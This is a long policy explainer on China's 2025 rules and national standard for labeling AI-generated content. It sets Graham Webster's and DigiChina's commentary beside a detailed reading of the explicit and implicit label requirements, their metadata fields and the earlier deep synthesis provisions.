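# Graham Webster and DigiChina on China's 2025 rules for labeling AI-generated content

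## What Webster and DigiChina have published on the labeling rules

The Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Measures) are Chinese rules that require companies to label text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes made with AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that leads on these rules, issued them with the ministries for public security and for industry and information technology, and the broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration. The notice is dated 7 March 2025 and appeared on the CAC's website a week later. Some English versions, including the CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), use "identifying" in the title instead of the usual "labeling". A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025 (the standard), sets out how companies must make the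 labels. The title page of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives an issue date of 28 February, but the CAC released the standard with the Measures on 14 March, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Both took effect on 1 September 2025, when technology companies and social media platforms had to start marking AI material clearly, according to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

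The Measures distinguish two kinds of label. An explicit label is a mark that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. An implicit label is a mark that people do not readily notice, placed in the file's data by technical means, such as an entry recording which company's service made the picture. Software can read this entry, which is a form of metadata, or information stored in a file about the file. Both definitions come from Article 3 of the Measures, in China Law Translate's English text, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces.

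### Webster and the DigiChina Project

Graham Webster is a research scholar in Stanford University's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and editor-in-chief of the DigiChina Project. He trained in journalism and East Asian studies. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Graham Webster*, he worked in Beijing as a technology reporter for CNET News and other outlets. From 2012 to 2017 he worked at Yale Law School, where he was responsible for "Track 2" dialogues, in which American and Chinese experts and former officials discuss problems between the two countries.

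DigiChina translates and explains Chinese technology policy for English readers. It began informally among people at think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to colleagues who couldn't read Chinese. They took the idea to New America, a Washington think tank, and found partners at Leiden, Harvard and MIT. Webster told this history in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from around the time of the 2020 US presidential election. By then more than 40 people had contributed, and the project had published over 80 translations and analyses. Webster argued that the work was useful because people in Washington often call Chinese technology policy secret, although anyone who reads Chinese can read much of it. DigiChina says that since 2017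 it has covered the Cybersecurity Law, data governance, artificial intelligence and China's push for technological independence. The Ford Foundation is its main funder.

Translation has since become less central to DigiChina's work. In an August 2025 interview for the Tech Policy Press podcast (Hendrix 2025, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*), Webster said that DigiChina had at first done "a lot of just translating the raw policy documents". Translation had become "a little less important" in recent years, he said, though the project still produced periodic in-depth reports on subjects such as cross-border data flows. He gave no reason for the change, but a likely one is that others now do the translating. In spring 2025, DigiChina gathered specialists to discuss Xi Jinping's remarks on AI to the Politburo, and its *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* referred readers to a translation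 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The archive of DigiChina's newsletter runs from January 2023 to May 2025, and the last headline announcing a translation dates from April 2023. Later items are an essay on data transfers, a report on US–China data barriers, a piece on China's AI safety institute and two expert forums.

### Who translated which text

DigiChina's main contribution on labeling is a translation of draft rules that the CAC released for comment in January 2022. The draft covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using generative algorithms to make or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, and already called for prominent labels on synthetic media. Rogier Creemers, a Leiden scholar and one of DigiChina's founders, translated it as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*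 (Creemers, 2022). Webster edited the translation with reference to another version by China Law Translate. The final provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, and an editor's note at the top of DigiChina's page directs readers to China Law Translate for them.

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) produced a second DigiChina translation that mentions labels, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, again with Webster as editor. It translates the CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI. A single sentence in Article 16 requires providers to mark generated images, videos and other content as the deep synthesis provisions specify.

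DigiChina appears to have published no translation of the 2025 Measures and no article about them, and Webster's newsletter, *Here It Comes*, appears to have no issue on them. English commentary on the standard includes Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which explains that a mandatory national standard has almost the force of law. Its writer had followed the labeling rules since the September 2024 draft.

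| Chinese text | English translation |
|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions, draft of January 2022 | Creemers, for DigiChina |
| Deep synthesis provisions, final text, in force 10 January 2023 | China Law Translate |
| Generative AI measures, draft of April 2023 | Huang and colleagues, for DigiChina |
| The Measures, March 2025 | China Law Translate, reproduced by AGORA |

The Measures refer service providers (companies whose services generate or edit content with AI) to Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions for when an explicit label is compulsory. In the 2022 draft, Article 17 is about dispelling rumors, so anyone following that reference needs China Law Translate's version of the final provisions.

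Webster also commented on the deep synthesis provisions when they came into force. He wrote on Twitter that the world could learn from "China's early and proactive attempt" to deal with a shared problem, despite differences in political system and government aims, as Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune in *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*. He told the Wall Street Journal that the rules were one of the first large-scale efforts of their kind, and that observers abroad would see how they worked in practice and affected businesses. IAPP's *China's deepfake regulation takes effect Jan. 10* includes another of his remarks to the newspaper, that China was learning about the technology's effects along with everyone else but "moving forward with mandatory rules and enforcement more quickly". Webster gives his view of what the labels are and whom they bind in the 2025 podcast.

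### The August 2025 interview

Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, published the conversation on 3 August 2025, soon after Webster returned from nine days in China and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of it concerns two documents from late July: China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the Trump administration's AI action plan. Labeling comes up when Hendrix asks whether AI regulation in China is all top-down and national. Webster answers off the cuff for a few minutes, without naming the Measures or mentioning the standard or the 1 September effective date.

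Webster said that most regulation relevant to AI in China comes from the central government and rests on what he calls "the three laws": the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 2017, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021. They place duties on network operators and on anyone who handles data, and those duties have "downstream effects" on recommendation algorithms and generated media. He gave an example unrelated to labeling: a Chinese company may not use personal data it has collected to charge one customer more than another, though he had seen reports of American companies trying to do so. The deep synthesis rules, which were aimed at deepfakes and other deceptive content, and the generative AI rules that followed ChatGPT build on the three laws.

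The legal texts support this, though the two data laws underlie the labeling duty only indirectly, through the earlier rules on which the Measures build. Of the three laws, Article 1 of the Measures lists only the Cybersecurity Law as a basis, alongside the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The first article of the 2022 deep synthesis draft lists all three laws.

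Webster then discussed enforcement. Every year the authorities announce a "Clean and Bright", or Qinglang, campaign against online content and conduct that the CAC judges unlawful or harmful. Webster said the 2025 campaign was about AI labels on posts by *zimeiti*, literally "self-media", meaning influencers and other people who publish independently. The rules required them to label generated content, and officials were now "going out" to enforce this.

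Describing the label influencers had to add, Webster told Hendrix that "this isn't some profound bit of encrypted embedded labeling of images" but a conspicuous notice that AI had generated the content, "and that's just the rules now." This is accurate for influencers, since Article 10 of the Measures requires people who post generated content to declare it and use the platform's labeling function. It doesn't cover the whole scheme, because Article 5 also requires service providers to put an implicit label in the metadata of the files they produce. That requirement is still fairly simple. The Measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are the closest they come to the elaborate embedded marking Webster had in mind.

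Webster mentioned metadata a moment later, when he turned to platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. He said they have two duties. If a user labels an upload as AI-generated, the platform must make sure the label stays on as the content circulates. The platform must also try to detect generated content itself, from metadata or "other detectable hallmarks of generated stuff." This second duty closely matches Article 6 of the Measures, which requires distribution platforms (services on which users publish content) to check the metadata and look for other traces of AI. Webster described it in the present tense, but Article 6 was not yet in force on 3 August. His phrase "rules now" therefore covered both duties that already applied under the deep synthesis provisions and duties that companies were still preparing for.

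Webster's most general claim about the system was that it is "robust" and "kind of coherent", with interlocking parts that are "already operating". Besides labeling, the claim covers the data laws, the rules on generative AI and the censorship duties that platforms had been meeting for years, partly with their own machine learning. His evidence that the system worked was that the major Chinese companies were used to all of it. That is good evidence that companies know what the state expects of them, but it doesn't show how many AI-generated videos carry a label. In early August 2025, nobody could have measured what the Measures would achieve.

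Webster also qualified his praise. Earlier in the conversation he had called the structure "not totally comprehensive", and the coherence he saw in it was in how it regulates current uses of generative AI. He found Chinese regulators much more hands-off about the risks of future, more capable systems, and saw no serious consideration of an existential threat from a superintelligent model.

### Public protection and political censorship

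According to Webster, the overall aim of the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI is to preserve the integrity of the information space as the Chinese state sees it. He saw part of that aim as serving "legitimate public safety and civil law interests" that people in other countries would recognize. The other part is political censorship, meant to prevent rebellion and keep people from saying forbidden things about 1989 or calling Xi Jinping an idiot.

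Two drafts that DigiChina translated combine protections for people's rights with political controls on content. Article 6 of the 2022 draft prohibits using deep synthesis to harm other people's reputation, image rights or privacy, and in the same sentence prohibits content that incites subversion of state power. The 2023 draft on generative AI requires output to reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and also forbids discrimination and intellectual property infringement.

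The political half is harder to see in the Measures themselves. Article 1 gives their purposes as the healthy development of AI, uniform labeling, the protection of citizens' and organizations' lawful rights, and the public interest. Labels do not remove content, and a notice that a video is synthetic can protect viewers from fraud whatever the politics of the state requiring it. But an implicit label also contains the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, and under Article 12 service providers are to share labeling information to help fight "related illegal and criminal activities". Since Chinese law counts some political speech as illegal, a system that helps the police trace a scam could also help them trace banned political speech. Webster did not make this argument about labels specifically; his remark about censorship was about the wider body of rules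 they belong to.

### The contrast with the United States

Webster compared China with the United States several times in the interview and found the contrast most vivid in regulation. China had detailed rules for generative AI, data and technology in critical infrastructure. Washington's emphasis, he said, was to "deregulate or not regulate and build", with barriers only where they helped beat an adversary. The United States also had a patchwork of state laws instead of a central data privacy law, while China's rules were national apart from some experimental zones for things like self-driving cars and cross-border data. Webster had studied the Trump administration's action plan but told Hendrix that he had not read the executive orders issued with it, so he was comparing a body of Chinese regulation with an American statement of policy. It troubled him that he could not see where anyone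 would find the leverage to regulate American companies if they were "set free", whatever international effort China proposed.

Webster thought the two countries had come closer together on speech. Hendrix asked about the passages on ideological neutrality in the American plan, and Webster replied that they were "a hell of an echo" for someone who had spent years translating Chinese technology law. Chinese regulations tend to open with vague duties to respect the public good, which he reads as meaning that the state can declare any content illegal. The American plan called for AI systems to be objective while ruling out any mention of diversity, equity and inclusion, and Webster called this political censorship too. He thought such clauses made sense in China, as the product of a single-party state, but should be "obviously illegal" in the United States, though he added that he is not a lawyer.

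## How the 2025 rules build on the deep synthesis provisions

The Measures are the fifth set of national rules since 2019 to require labels on synthetic content. Applying them requires consulting the deep synthesis provisions, because Article 4, on explicit labels, and Article 5, on implicit ones, both refer to duties that the provisions created in 2022. Those duties had already changed once, between the draft DigiChina translated and the final text.

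### The sequence from 2019 to 2025

Chinese regulators started with audio and video. The 2019 provisions on online audio-video services required prominent labels on non-authentic recordings made or spread with deep learning or virtual reality, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). In the Cyberspace Administration of China's Q&A on the provisions, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), an official gave deepfakes as one reason for the rules.

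The algorithmic recommendation provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, cover companies that select and rank what people see. Article 9 requires a company that finds unlabeled synthetic content to label it before spreading it further (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022).

The deep synthesis draft came out four weeks after the agencies signed those provisions. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the term "deep synthesis" came from industry, where the technology company Tencent promoted it as a milder replacement for "deepfakes". The agencies issued the final text on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. Sheehan writes that CAC officials soon judged the deep synthesis rules insufficient for chatbots and drafted the generative AI measures of 2023, which put more emphasis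 on text and training data. The April 2023 draft of those measures left labeling to the deep synthesis provisions.

A draft of the Measures followed in September 2024 and was open for comment until 14 October, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024). The final version came in March 2025. The CAC went further in March 2026, when it announced an initiative to make platforms use standard, compulsory tags on short videos, according to Yang's *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (2026).

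### The January 2022 draft

Article 13 of the draft, in Creemers's translation, applied to everything a deep synthesis service produced. The provider had to add marks that did not interfere with use, keep logs, and make sure published content could be identified and traced.

Article 14 required a prominent label for five kinds of service:

- text services that simulate a person, such as chatbots and writing tools
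- synthetic or imitated voices
- generated or altered faces and bodies in images and video
- immersive virtual scenes
- any other service that generates content or significantly changes it

The draft also indicated roughly where each label should go. For example, the label could appear in the note about a text's source or as a spoken notice in a recording. The fifth category is broad enough to cover almost any generator. Services outside the list only had to offer users a labeling function and tell them they could use it.

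Under Article 15, a provider that found content without its required label had to stop spreading it immediately and could resume only after adding the label. Article 16, which did not mention labels, required app stores to verify the security assessments and official filings of deep synthesis apps, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that broke the rules.

Article 22 covered breaches of any of these four articles. Where no higher law set a penalty, the regulator would warn the company, set a deadline for correction and suspend the related business in the meantime. If the company refused, or the case was serious, the regulator would order it to stop updating information and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000), an amount that would have threatened a large platform less than the suspension.

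### What the final provisions changed

The most important change from the draft concerns visible labels. Article 17 of the final text, which AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) reproduces in China Law Translate's English, lists the same five kinds of service as the draft. The draft required a label for all of them, but the final text requires one only where they "might cause confusion or mislead the public". An app that turns selfies into obvious cartoons would have needed a label under the draft, but its maker can now argue that nobody would take the result for a photograph. OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing, so the company must judge first, and the regulator may later disagree.

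It is also unclear whether the test applies to a whole service or to each piece of content. China Law Translate's wording applies it to services, while OCPL describes it as a test of content. If it applies to services, a company with a realistic face generator must label every face the generator makes, including those that would fool nobody, whereas a test of content would let the company decide picture by picture. Article 4 of the Measures supports applying the test to services, since it refers to whether the provider's "services" fall within the situations in Article 17.

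The agencies loosened other duties too. The final Article 17 requires only that labels be in a "reasonable position", without the draft's suggestions for each medium. The agencies moved the general duty to mark content from Article 13 to Article 16 and dropped its requirement that content be traceable. They also removed the duty to halt unlabeled content, perhaps because the algorithmic recommendation provisions already had a similar one.

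The final text also narrowed who must label. The draft's definition of service providers included companies that supply only the technology. The final provisions define these "technical supporters" separately, and Articles 16 and 17 apply only to service providers. A company that licenses a model to an app maker therefore has no labeling duty under those two articles, unless it also offers a service.

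The final provisions are stricter than the draft in two places. Article 13 extends the app stores' duties to other platforms that distribute apps, and requires routine management and emergency response as well as checks before listing. Article 18, which has no counterpart in the draft, forbids anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the labels.

| Duty | Draft, January 2022 | Final provisions, in force January 2023 | Measures, in force September 2025 |
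|---|---|---|---|
| Technical mark | Art. 13: on all output, with logs; content must be traceable | Art. 16: on all output, with logs | Art. 5: implicit label in metadata, including the provider's name or code |
| Visible label | Art. 14: five kinds of service | Art. 17: same five kinds, if the public might be confused | Art. 4: same condition, with positions for each medium |
| Unlabeled content | Art. 15: stop spreading it until labeled | None | Art. 6: platform adds a notice |
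| App stores | Art. 16: check assessments and filings | Art. 13: same, plus wider management duties | Art. 7: check labeling materials |
| Tampering with labels | None | Art. 18: no removal by technical means | Art. 10: no malicious removal or forgery, and no tools for it |
| Penalties | Art. 22: warning, suspension, fine of up to 100,000 yuan | Art. 22: under other laws and regulations | Art. 13: under other laws, regulations and rules |

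### From the provisions to the Measures

In the text from AGORA, Article 4 of the Measures keeps the confusion test only by citing Article 17 of the provisions, so a company that reads the Measures alone will not learn that the test exists. The test does not apply to implicit labels, because Article 16 of the provisions does not include it.

Much of the detail in the 2025 rules restores what the agencies had cut from the 2022 draft. The rules again specify where labels go in each medium, with a longer list of positions. A video, for instance, must have a notice on its starting screen or around the playback area. The rules also restore traceability, through the provider's details and the reference number in the implicit label. A CAC statement from March 2025, which zgm.cn (2025) reposted, includes supervision and tracing among the purposes of labels.

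The Measures require distribution platforms to check uploads, and app stores to ask developers whether they offer generative AI and then check their labeling materials. Neither duty has a precedent in the provisions. The provisions required services outside Article 17's compulsory list to tell users that they *may* label their content, but Article 10 of the Measures requires users to label it when they publish it.

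Article 10 of the Measures also extends the ban on tampering to forging labels and supplying tools to remove them, but it prohibits only "malicious" acts. Article 18 of the provisions, which remains in force, has no such qualifier, so a person who removes a label by technical means for an innocent reason may comply with the Measures and still break the provisions.

Article 9 raises a similar problem for companies. It lets a provider supply content without an explicit label if the user asks, as long as the service agreement makes the user's duties clear and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. Article 17 of the provisions contains no such exception, and a document that implements a rule normally cannot add exceptions to it. The risk to companies is probably small, because the three agencies that issued the provisions also issued the Measures.

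### Why the Measures contain no fines of their own

The Measures have no clause repealing the deep synthesis provisions. Inside Privacy describes the Measures as implementing the earlier labeling requirements, and OCPL concludes that they do not replace the provisions. In a statement copied on zgm.cn, the CAC says the Measures refine the labeling requirements in earlier departmental rules.

The two texts also differ in legal rank. Three ministers signed the provisions as Order No. 12 (Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022). That makes them a departmental rule, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) lists them as one. The CAC's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) sent the Measures to local offices as notice No. 2 of 2025. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, calls them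 a "normative document" in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). China's Administrative Penalty Law allows departmental rules to set warnings and limited fines, but it does not let normative documents create penalties.

Article 13 of the Measures leaves punishment to existing laws, regulations and departmental rules. Article 22 of the deep synthesis provisions is the obvious source of a penalty, but its final version dropped the fine that was in the draft. It refers to "relevant laws and administrative regulations", with heavier penalties for serious consequences. To fine a company for a missing label under Article 22, a regulator therefore has to find an applicable penalty in a higher-ranking law or regulation, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

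The algorithmic recommendation provisions still specify an amount for fines. In DigiChina's translation, Article 31 sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of several duties, including the duty to label synthetic content before spreading it further. As in the deep synthesis draft, the fine applies only where higher laws set no penalty, and only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is grave. The article clearly covers platforms that recommend videos by algorithm. Read literally, it could also cover AI generators, because Article 2 counts "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms as recommendation technology.

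Article 21 of the final provisions also lets regulators require a provider to suspend information updates or new user registrations if they find that its deep synthesis service carries larger security risks. A service with millions of users would lose far more from such a suspension than from a fine of 100,000 yuan.

### Translation choices that affect the meaning

The Chinese texts use one word, 标识 (*biaoshi*), for all of these labels, visible or not. It can be a noun or a verb, and English translators have rendered it in several ways. Creemers's translation of the draft uses "marks" in Article 13 and "label" in Article 14. Within Article 14, it renders 显著标识, "prominent label", as "clear label" for text and faces but "clear indication" for voices and virtual scenes. The Chinese phrase is the same in all four cases, but an English reader might conclude that voices needed something weaker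 than a label.

In China Law Translate's version of the final provisions, in AGORA, Article 16 requires providers to attach "symbols" and Article 17 requires them to attach a "label". Article 18 protects both, but calls them "labels". "Symbols" suggests something people can see, but the Measures base the implicit, or hidden, label on Article 16, so anyone tracing that label to its source in English could easily miss it.

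DigiChina's translation of Article 9 of the algorithmic recommendation provisions omits the word "prominent". It refers to synthetic content that "has not been marked with an indicator", where the Chinese again has 显著标识 ("prominent indicator"). Under the English wording, a hidden mark in the metadata would seem to be enough.

The word "Identifying" in English titles of the Measures, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), causes a different confusion because it could suggest rules about detecting AI content. Chinese has another word for recognizing something, 识别 (*shibie*). Under Article 13 of the 2022 draft, providers add a 标识 so that they can 识别 the content later. Creemers's translation, "self-identified", suggests that the content identifies itself, while the Chinese more naturally means that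 the provider must be able to recognize and trace its own output.

The confusion test also loses a little meaning in translation. China Law Translate uses "mislead the public", which hints at an intention to deceive. The Chinese 误认 means to mistake one thing for another, so an honest artist's realistic video could meet the test. Mollman came closer in Fortune by describing deepfakes that "might be misconstrued as real".

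The most awkward case is Article 2 of the Measures, which sets out who has to follow them. China Law Translate's English version applies them to service providers that "meet the requirements" of the three earlier sets of rules, which could suggest that a company that breaks those rules is exempt from labeling. The Chinese text refers to providers in the circumstances those rules cover, whether or not they comply.

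## What the explicit and implicit labels must contain

The Measures leave many details of the labels unspecified. Article 4, in the English text on AGORA, requires "conspicuous" notices in "appropriate" places, and Article 5 only outlines what an implicit label should record. The standard specifies the measurements and file format, and Article 11 makes the standard compulsory. In Chinese standards, the word 应 (*ying*) marks a requirement, though the full English translation by Geopolitechs mostly renders it as "should", which sounds like advice.

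### When each label is compulsory

Whether a service needs an explicit label depends on the confusion test in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions. An annex to the standard lists nine typical cases. Bond and Ren (2025), in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, point out that three of them go beyond the kinds of service that Article 17 names: making images from text, making music, and making video from text or images. The annex is only informative and keeps the condition about confusion, but the maker of an image generator would now find it hard to argue that such services lie outside the rule. Music is an odd addition, since a song rarely depicts anything a listener could take for a real event. The confusion is presumably about whether a person wrote or performed the song.

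Implicit labels go on everything a service generates, even if no one could mistake it for real, because they serve a different purpose from explicit labels. The Standardization Administration of China says explicit labels are mainly meant to inform the public that AI made something, while implicit labels are mainly meant to record information about it. Viewers don't need a warning about an obvious cartoon, but a platform or the police may still want to know where it came from. OCPL describes the implicit label as a technical backbone that platforms and authorities can check independently. The label also has little effect on users, because metadata doesn't change how a picture looks.

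Trivium China (2025) gives a more political explanation. It argues that regulators worry generated content will break censorship rules, so they are tying such content into China's wider system for tracing and controlling what people publish. That would also explain why even harmless content needs a record of its source.

### Explicit labels in each medium

A written or spoken label must contain 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") or the letters "AI", along with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesized") or both. The shortest wording that qualifies is "AI生成". Read literally, the requirement excludes the English phrase "AI-generated", because it contains neither 生成 nor 合成.

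| Where the label goes | Form | Position | Minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None |
| Images | Words | Edge or corner | Text height 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or Morse rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but speech at normal speed |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; middle and end optional | Text height 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
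| Virtual scenes | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; later points optional | Text height 5% of the shortest side |
| Interface around the content | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | No size; must stay on display |

An icon alone is not enough to label images, video or virtual scenes. The standard also requires a legible typeface for these three, but it mentions color only for text and interface labels. A provider that put pale gray lettering over a white sky could point to that gap, although a regulator would probably reply that such faint lettering is not legible.

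Providers can label audio with a spoken notice or with the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short), which few listeners would understand. A spoken notice is more useful and doesn't take long. The standard puts normal Chinese speech at about 120 to 160 characters a minute, so the six characters of 人工智能生成 take between 2.25 and 3 seconds. For voice assistants, customer service lines and navigation, "beginning" and "end" refer to a single round of interaction, so an assistant that relied on spoken labels would have to repeat them in every exchange. Article 4 of the Measures allows a notice on the app's screen instead, which would avoid the repetition.

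English accounts of the video rule differ. AGORA's text, which has a typing error at the key word, seems to let providers choose between the opening picture and the area around the player, whereas the summary by HSF Kramer (2025) lists both. The standard clearly requires the label inside the video to be in the opening picture. The two seconds are measured at normal playback speed, so someone watching at double speed sees the label for one second. Someone who joins later may miss it.

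Article 4 requires providers that let users download, copy or export AI-generated content to make sure the files contain a compliant explicit label, because a notice on a website or app is no longer visible once a user saves the content elsewhere. A chatbot company can't rely on a line at the bottom of the chat window if users can save the pictures its chatbot makes.

### The metadata fields

The implicit label is a short string of text inside the file. Annex E of the standard, which is binding, requires the field's name to include "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, and gives the string seven entries:

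| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI generated the content, 2 if it possibly did, 3 if someone suspects it did |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service provider that generated the content |
| ProduceID | The service provider's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the service provider |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform |
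| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

A service provider always writes 1 because it knows the content is AI-generated. The other two values are for platforms that find no implicit label in an upload. They write 2 if the user declares the content to be AI-generated, and 3 if only their own detection indicates that it is.

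When a service provider first writes the label, no platform has handled the file yet, so the provider enters its own name or code and its own number for both producer and distributor. A file may contain only one such label, with room for one distributor. The label can therefore link a file to its producer and one platform, but not to every platform the file has passed through.

None of the seven entries is for the user's name, the prompt, the date or the AI model. But the deep synthesis provisions require service providers to keep logs, and an investigator who finds a ProduceID can ask the company for the matching record, which will reveal only as much as the company has logged.

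The two reserved entries are meant to protect the label from tampering. The standard's example is a string of 40 letters and digits that a provider computes from the metadata with a hash function, whose result changes if the input is altered. The standard calls this a digital signature, but a real signature also needs a secret key. A plain hash would be weak protection because a forger could change the label and compute a new hash. A further guide, adopted on 28 August 2025, sets out technical requirements and formats for this protection, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025).

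### Provider codes and file formats

Companies may identify themselves by name or by code. Codes fit the format better because values must consist mainly of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, which makes it hard to use a company name in Chinese characters.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote a guide to the codes and adopted it on 14 March 2025, the day the CAC released the Measures. The committee had taken comments on the draft from 23 January to 5 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025). The guide covers both service providers and distribution platforms, so software can read the codes for producers and distributors in the same way.

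Bond and Ren write that the identity information can be a company's unified social credit code, the number under which Chinese organizations register, or a citizen's identification number. The second presumably applies when one person runs a service, since the standard's definition of a service provider includes individuals. That person could have to put their own identification number in every file the service makes. The entry describes the service, so an ordinary chatbot user's number would not appear in a picture.

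The standard says what the string must look like but not exactly where it belongs in each type of file, which a platform's software needs to know to find it. TC260 specified the location for images in another guide, also adopted on 28 August 2025. The guide places the string in XMP, a metadata format many image programs already use, and gives the exact location for JPEG, PNG, GIF and other file types, along with sample code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). Companies had seen a draft in June, but those that waited for the final version had only four days before the rules took effect.

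The format has since become a routine setting for developers. In Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, one set of instructions controls both the visible mark on a video and the hidden "AIGC" string, with "1" already filled in as the label.

### Digital watermarks

In the Measures and the standard, a digital watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, not the visible text on a picture that English writers often call a watermark. For example, a program might slightly change the colors of thousands of pixels in a pattern that other software can detect. Removing a good watermark means altering the picture, but someone can delete metadata without doing so because it is stored separately from the picture data in the same file.

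Article 5 of the Measures only encourages watermarks. The standard permits them, and its diagram of implicit labels puts them in a dashed box with a note that the document does not require them. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a separate standard numbered GB/T 45909-2025, gives guidance on implementing them. The "/T" means it is a recommended standard.

The agencies thus required the simpler method and left the sturdier one optional. The EU took nearly the opposite approach. Bond and Ren note that its AI Act requires machine-readable marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but gives far less detail on how to make them. A Chinese company can check its metadata against seven named entries, but a label that is easy to remove can still pass.

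### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a realistic photograph of a flooded city street, and the chatbot produces a 1920 × 1080 pixel PNG. People could easily mistake the picture for a news photo, so it needs an explicit label as well as an implicit one.

In a picture 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, the label's text must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5% of the shortest side. The minimum is the same for an upright picture of 1080 by 1920. The standard's example for images has 人工智能生成合成 in the bottom right corner. Chinese characters are roughly square, so at the minimum height these eight would take up about 432 pixels, a little over a fifth of the wide picture's width. "AI生成" would take up less than half of that.

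A draft guide from August 2023 was more lenient. It accepted text 20 pixels high, or text covering 0.3% of the screen, according to Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The new minimum for this picture is 2.7 times the 20-pixel height, and it grows with the image. At twice the resolution, the label would need to be 108 pixels high, while 20-pixel text would be less than 1% of the picture's height.

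Even so, the required text can look small. On a phone that shows the picture 6 centimeters wide and about 3.4 centimeters high, the label is about 1.7 millimeters high.

The service provider also writes the implicit label. With invented names and numbers, and the optional security entries left empty, it could look like this:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"EXAMPLE-AI",
"ProduceID":"IMG-000123",
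"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"EXAMPLE-AI",
"PropagateID":"IMG-000123",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

If the user posts the picture, the platform reads the "1" and adds its own details. ContentPropagator might become "EXAMPLE-PLATFORM" and PropagateID "POST-000456", while the first three entries stay the same. If the user had instead asked for a copy without visible text, Article 9 of the Measures would have allowed the provider to leave out the 54-pixel label. The provider would still have had to include the metadata, as OCPL emphasizes.

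### Webster's remark about a conspicuous label

Webster was describing the 2025 Qinglang campaign when he told Hendrix that the label was a conspicuous notice and nothing "encrypted". The CAC announced the campaign on 21 February, before it released the Measures. According to Inside Privacy (2025), the campaign's aims for AI included stronger labeling, action against false information and the regulation of AI applications.

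The description fits the influencers Webster had in mind, who need no technical skill to meet their duty under Article 10 of the Measures. He didn't mention a test of whether content could confuse the public, and none applies to them, because Article 10 covers any generated content they publish through a platform.

He was also right that the scheme doesn't depend on encryption. Anyone with a program that displays metadata can read the string in the example above. Alibaba Cloud asks developers to convert the string to Base64, but that is a data-transfer format that anyone can reverse. The security entries, where a company might use cryptography, are optional.

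The remark leaves out the compulsory implicit label, and when Webster discussed metadata, he didn't say that the companies generating the content would have to add it. The omission matters because the two labels give different information. Viewers can see from a visible "AI生成" that a picture is AI-generated, while a platform or an investigator can use the metadata to identify which company's service made it and which record to ask for.

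When a user declares an upload as AI-generated and it has no implicit label, Article 6 requires the platform to show a notice and to write the platform's name or code, a reference number and the content's status into the metadata. An influencer who makes this declaration sees only a button and a line of text, not the metadata it adds.

The Measures also use the word "conspicuous", but the standard doesn't always guarantee that a label will be conspicuous. The notice that a platform shows beside a post is most naturally read as an interface label, which must be legible and stay on display but has no minimum size.

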